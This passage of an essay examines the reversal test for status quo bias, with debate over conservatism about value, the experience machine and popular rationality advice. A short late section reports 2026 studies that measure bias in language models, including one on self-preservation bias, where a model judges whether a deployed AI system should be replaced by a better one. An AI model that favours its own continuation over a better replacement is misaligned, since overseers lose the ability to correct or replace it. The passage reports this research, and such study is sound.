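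Many consequentialists would reject that step, because they think an act is right only if its results are good. If Nebel is right, conservatism can help someone defend the judgement that enhancement would have bad results. Otherwise, a follower of Cohen can grant that enhancement would have better results and still oppose it. The reversal test does not apply to that position, but anyone who takes it gives up the claim that enhancement would have bad results, which is the claim Bostrom and Ord set out to dispute.

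*Against Conservatism About Value* objects more bluntly that Cohen's principle is status quo bias turned into a theory. Nebel agrees that the principle supports the bias, and reports that Pugh and colleagues suspect the same, but he denies that this makes it irrational. The objection still has some force, because people's intuitions about the David may come from the bias that is in dispute.

An example by the philosopher O'Brien may help to settle this. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the other, it begins to exist at that moment and lasts for ever. The person choosing will live alongside it in both cases. Anyone who prefers the second history seems to object to destruction itself, since neither history is the status quo. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, accepts that some people may have this intuition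 but doubts that it is strong enough to explain why nearly everyone is loyal to what they already have.

### Enhancement that keeps what is valuable

Pugh and colleagues mostly set aside doubts about Cohen's principle and ask what would follow from it. They conclude that it doesn't support a general objection to enhancement. Cohen held that justice always outweighs the conservative bias, and he wanted to remove the influence of bad luck on how people fare. Being born with less ability is a clear case of bad luck, so his views may support some kinds of genetic enhancement.

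Some enhancements would also preserve what people value. A drug that prevented the normal loss of memory and hearing in old age would preserve existing abilities. Pugh and colleagues imagine a husband whose envy is straining his marriage. After therapy fails, he takes a drug to reduce his envy so that he can keep his marriage, which he values much more.

Pugh and colleagues also distinguish improving a thing from replacing it. All Souls, Cohen's college at Oxford, has added plumbing and electricity over the centuries and remained the same college. Putting a modern glass tower in the middle of its main quad would be closer to replacing it, however slowly the tower was built. Parents can likewise love their children as they are and still help them improve. Pugh and colleagues do think that Cohen's view gives people a reason to be wary of sudden and radical changes to human nature. But few people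 would call the rise in average IQ scores over several generations a loss.

Speed might be a real difference between the two routes to 110. In Bostrom and Ord's story, people recover gradually as the poison leaves their brains, whereas a therapy for healthy people might work much faster. A conservative could therefore welcome the recovery and object to the therapy. This would justify introducing the therapy slowly, but hardly doing without it.

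### What should a conservative say when the poison fades?

Just before the poison fades, the average is 100, and people's ways of life may be no different from those in a society that never had the poison. If a rise to 110 would destroy something valuable in one society, it would destroy it in the other too. A consistent follower of Cohen therefore has as much reason to hold the average at 100 now as they had to oppose enhancement before. They can still refuse to poison the water, because that would damage existing people, who are also valuable. But if the therapy is a daily pill, they should be willing to ask everyone to stop taking it. If they aren't, their opposition to enhancement probably doesn't come from a wish to conserve.

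Conservatives could try to protect whatever will exist if nobody acts, instead of what exists now. This would favour 100 in a healthy society and 110 when the poison is fading. But when the poison first arrived, doing nothing would have led to 90, so the principle would have counted against taking the therapy, which few conservatives would want to accept.

Cohen's principle would also give a conservative in the poisoned society a reason to prevent the rise in the average and, soon afterwards, a reason to preserve its results, because the ways of life at 110 would then exist and deserve protection. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises this problem with an example in which All Souls becomes, among other things, a Christian rock record label. If the college could reverse the change the next day, Cohen would surely want it to, but his principle gives a reason to keep the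 record label. Quigley notes that Cohen accepted this consequence and considered it a shortcoming.

Nebel's later view avoids some of this. He proposes that people have reason to preserve certain things, most clearly other people, when being preserved is good for them. A modest rise in intelligence doesn't destroy anyone and will probably benefit them, so the view gives little reason to prevent it. The view also gives a strong reason not to poison anyone.

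Quigley instead bases conservatism on attachment, which takes time to form and fades slowly. After the rise, people might miss their old way of life for some years while they grew attached to the new one. That loss would be painful and is a real reason for caution. But if it happens once and passes, it is a transition cost, which anyone answering the second question should already have counted.

Quigley also argues that people who always look for something better may be less happy than people who accept much of what they have. This is more relevant to the repeated version of the story. If intelligence rose by ten points every few years, people might never settle into a way of life long enough to enjoy it. They could reasonably want to wait before the next rise, even if each new level was better than the last.

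## How did the test spread, and how is it used now?

By April 2016, Clarke had counted more than 144 citations of Bostrom and Ord's article. He reported that many philosophers had used the reversal test to accuse others of status quo bias, but he knew of nobody who had applied the double reversal test in a published article or book.

One of the first applications appeared in the same year as the article. The legal scholar Adam Kolber applied the test to drugs that alter memory, according to *Reversal test*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Someone who thinks it would be bad for people to weaken their memories of an assault can ask whether strengthening them would be good. If not, they have to explain why such memories are already about as strong as they should be. That is hard because the same kind of assault leaves one victim with nightmares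 and another with only a faint memory.

Other philosophers changed the test. In a 2015 article on genetic diversity, Robert Sparrow used his own reversal test, which Clarke considered only loosely based on Bostrom and Ord's.

### An older way to reverse the question

The EA Forum page distinguishes the reversal test from an "alternative reversal test", in which you imagine that you have already made the change you are considering and ask whether you would change back. For example, an investor wondering whether to sell some shares can ask whether they would buy them today if they didn't own them.

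This swap question is older than Bostrom and Ord's article. Kolber used it in 1994 on the experience machine, a device imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and many philosophers have taken this to show that more matters than how a life feels from the inside. Kolber, and later the psychologist Joshua Greene, asked whether people already in the machine would unplug. Both suspected that most would refuse.

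The philosopher Felipe De Brigard put the question to 72 American undergraduates. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to unplug. Only 13% did when he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, and half did when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

The EA Forum page describes experiments by De Brigard and another philosopher, Dan Weijers, as having "on the whole vindicated" Kolber and Greene. That is generous for De Brigard's plain version, in which a small majority, 54%, chose to leave. The groups also averaged only 24 students, and in a group that size 54% is 13 against 11. Still, nearly half would stay in the machine, which is surprising if people refuse to plug in because they want to live in the real world. Some of them may have been unwilling to abandon friends and projects they had always believed were real, which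 is not obviously a bias.

### LessWrong, the EA Forum and popular advice

On LessWrong, a website about how to reason better, the test has stayed close to the original. The site's *Reversal Test* entry, last edited in September 2020, still requires a continuous parameter. Its example is people who oppose longer lives because of overpopulation.

Another LessWrong entry describes the test as a way to recognise "fallacious counterarguments against change", which claims too much. Someone who objects that longer lives would increase the population is probably right, even if they can't say why the present life span is best. Failing the test in this way is a reason to suspect that they are giving the point too much weight.

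The EA Forum page also goes further than Bostrom and Ord by concluding that if a change in one direction seems undesirable, people should regard the opposite change as desirable unless they have good reasons not to. A critic of cognitive enhancement who followed this advice would start to favour lowering people's intelligence. Bostrom and Ord ask the critic only for an explanation, and a critic who can't give one could instead drop the objection to enhancement. The page also lists the President's Council on Bioethics as a user of the test, but the council published its question about shorter lives three years before the test existed.

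Practical advice has mostly used the swap question. It appears in the *Checklist of Rationality Habits* (2012), which the Center for Applied Rationality wrote for participants in its workshops on clear thinking. Anna Salamon, one of the organisation's founders, posted the list on LessWrong that November, and the website Clearer Thinking (2016) later republished it. Lifehacker, a site of everyday tips, offers a similar exercise, in which readers consider whether they would move to another city for a $13,000 pay rise. Those who would not then imagine that they already live there, and consider whether they would take a $13,000 pay cut to move back.

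Julia Galef, another founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, includes a "status quo bias test" in her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021). According to Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's 'The Scout Mindset'* (2022), readers imagine that they have already changed their job, home, country or partner, and ask themselves whether they would actively choose their present situation. If they wouldn't, they probably prefer it less for its merits than because it is the status quo.

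The blogger Scott Alexander tries this test on American units in his *Book Review* of Galef (2021). He sometimes feels tempted to defend inches and miles, but he thinks that if America were already metric, everyone would call a proposal to adopt them crazy. He also accepts that a change can be more trouble than it is worth. For example, he finds his first name boring and would not switch to it from a more interesting one, but he doesn't bother to change it.

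The reversal test could not have helped him with either example. Inches and metres are not two points on a scale, so there is no opposite change to consider.

Davis Kingsley's *Reversal Tests in Argument and Debate* (2019) uses the name for yet another test, in which people ask whether they would accept the same kind of argument if someone made it for the other side. For instance, people in a group that is mocking someone for an unpopular belief can ask whether they would tolerate the same mockery of someone popular. This test can reveal partisan bias, regardless of which side favors the status quo.

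A reader objected that Bostrom and Ord had meant something else by the term. Kingsley replied that the basic move was similar but conceded that a different name might have been better. Kingsley also said, without explaining why, that Bostrom and Ord's own application was incorrect.

Someone can treat both sides alike and still ask for more evidence when a claim is less likely. Alexander would believe a friend who reported seeing a coyote in the California hills but would doubt one who reported a polar bear. Similarly, someone who rejects an argument from the other side may be biased, or may have good reason to find its conclusion less plausible from the start.

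### One decision tested both ways

The workshop checklist gives the example of Salamon's brother, who was deciding whether to move to Silicon Valley and look for a better-paid programming job. As Clearer Thinking reprints it, he imagined that he already lived there, asked himself whether he would take a $70,000 pay cut to move to Santa Barbara with his college friends, and decided that he wouldn't.

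If he had also been inclined to refuse the real move, status quo bias could explain it, but so could the cost of moving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that life in Silicon Valley would be worth $10,000 more to him overall, counting both the pay and the friends, but that moving in either direction would cost him $20,000 in money and trouble. He should then stay wherever he is, and he would refuse both moves without any bias.

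He can check this by supposing that the move is free. Without a bias, he would choose Silicon Valley from either city. But if he valued each city $15,000 more just because he was living in it, he would still stay put in both cases. That extra value might be a bias or a real attachment to the place, and he can't tell which from the swap question.

To use the reversal test, he would first need a quantity that can go up or down, such as the amount of pay he gives up for time with his friends. Moving would bring more pay and less time with them. The opposite change would be to work four days a week for less pay and see them more. If he thinks this would also make his life worse, he has to explain why his present balance is the best one.

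He might have a good explanation, because $70,000 is a large step and both changes could overshoot the best balance. A smaller step, such as one evening of paid overtime a week, would reveal more. He might then find that he should work slightly more or slightly less without leaving Santa Barbara, an option the swap question leaves out. But the swap question lets him compare the two cities as a whole, including the weather and his career prospects, without first reducing the choice to one quantity.

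The swap question also works when the status quo is at the end of a scale. Liron (2021), in *Seeing Status Quo Bias*, calls remote work the biggest recent example of the bias, because people overrated offices for years until the pandemic. Before then, a manager whose whole staff came in every day could oppose more remote work without facing the reverse question, because there was no remote work left to reduce. The manager could still have asked whether they would rent an office if everyone already worked from home.

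Liron adds that anyone who sees that a situation results mainly from status quo bias also sees a better world. That doesn't follow, because a manager may have kept the office for a bad reason and still be better off with it.

### Reversals as a way to measure bias in language models

In 2026 researchers used similar reversals to look for bias in language models. This work illustrates what a swap can measure when someone other than the respondent controls both versions of the question, but none of it applies Bostrom and Ord's test to a continuous parameter.

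In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for omission bias. In one scenario, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model is asked whether to have the deer killed. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless someone intervenes, and the model is asked whether to stop the friend. A model that consistently favoured one outcome would answer yes once and no once. A model that answers no both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets it die in the second.

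| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome favoured both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The table shows results for five of the eight models on 218 pairs of questions, with model sizes in billions of parameters. In each family, the larger model answered no to both questions in a pair less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so least often of all, but it often made the opposite mistake of choosing to act in both versions, so it was less consistent than the larger Llama.

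These figures are higher than they would be for an ordinary set of dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a model playing philosophers from five schools gave conflicting answers. On average, the eight models answered "no" twice in about 30% of these pairs, compared with about 17% of a random sample from the full set. Most of the models were also well over a year old when the study appeared.

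A model can answer "no" both times without having omission bias. "No" always meant doing nothing, so a model that generally tends to say no would get the same score. A person might also think it wrong to order a killing but not think they have to prevent one. Like Bostrom and Ord's test, the comparison reveals an inconsistency only if outcomes alone matter.

Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of reducing the bias. Prompts that encouraged a model to consider moral principles before answering made it more consistent, but they sometimes increased double yeses while reducing double noes.

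A second study, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), has a model decide twice whether to replace a deployed AI system with a better candidate, once in the role of the deployed system and once in the role of the candidate. The performance gain and switching cost are the same both times, so neither can justify a different answer. For Salamon's brother, by contrast, the cost of moving could justify staying in either city.

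This check is closer to Kingsley's question than to Galef's, because it tests whether a model favours its own side. A model that always chose to keep the deployed system would give the same answer in both roles, so the check would not detect status quo bias.

### Does using the test change people's judgements?

In *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, Caviola, Mannino and colleagues (2014) recommend the reversal test as a simple way to make the public debate less biased. Their theoretical article draws its evidence from earlier research on biases in general and reports no experiment on whether the test has this effect. They suggest that psychologists could study whether applying the test changes people's conclusions about enhancement.

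Their own argument is that more well-documented biases work against enhancement than in favour of it. They list six against it, including status quo bias, loss aversion and a preference for whatever seems natural. In favour of it, they list excessive optimism and the wish of people who already take enhancers to justify doing so. This only weakly supports their suspicion that the public is too hostile to enhancement. Counting biases doesn't show how strong each one is, and some of the six overlap, since loss aversion may be one of the causes of status quo bias.

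Caviola and colleagues accept that the biases do not refute any particular objection. They also say that if people's attitudes changed after learning about the biases or using a test like this one, this would suggest that bias had played a part. But people might also change their answers to please the experimenter.

Experience with teaching people about biases is not very encouraging. Alexander recalls that just learning that biases existed "didn't really seem to help much", and that the Center for Applied Rationality then spent about a decade trying techniques in dozens of workshops. Quillette reports that Galef reached a similar conclusion after teaching some of those workshops, and decided that people needed a different attitude to being wrong. These impressions come from people who know the work well, but they don't show how well the reversal test works for people who use it.

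An experiment could check whether the reversal test improves people's judgement or only persuades them to accept change. Some participants would apply the test to average intelligence, and others to the ratio of heart size to body size, which is probably already close to its best value. Comparison groups would think about the same topics for the same amount of time without the test. If the test made people as willing to enlarge the average heart as to raise intelligence, it would be persuading them to accept changes whether or not the changes were good.
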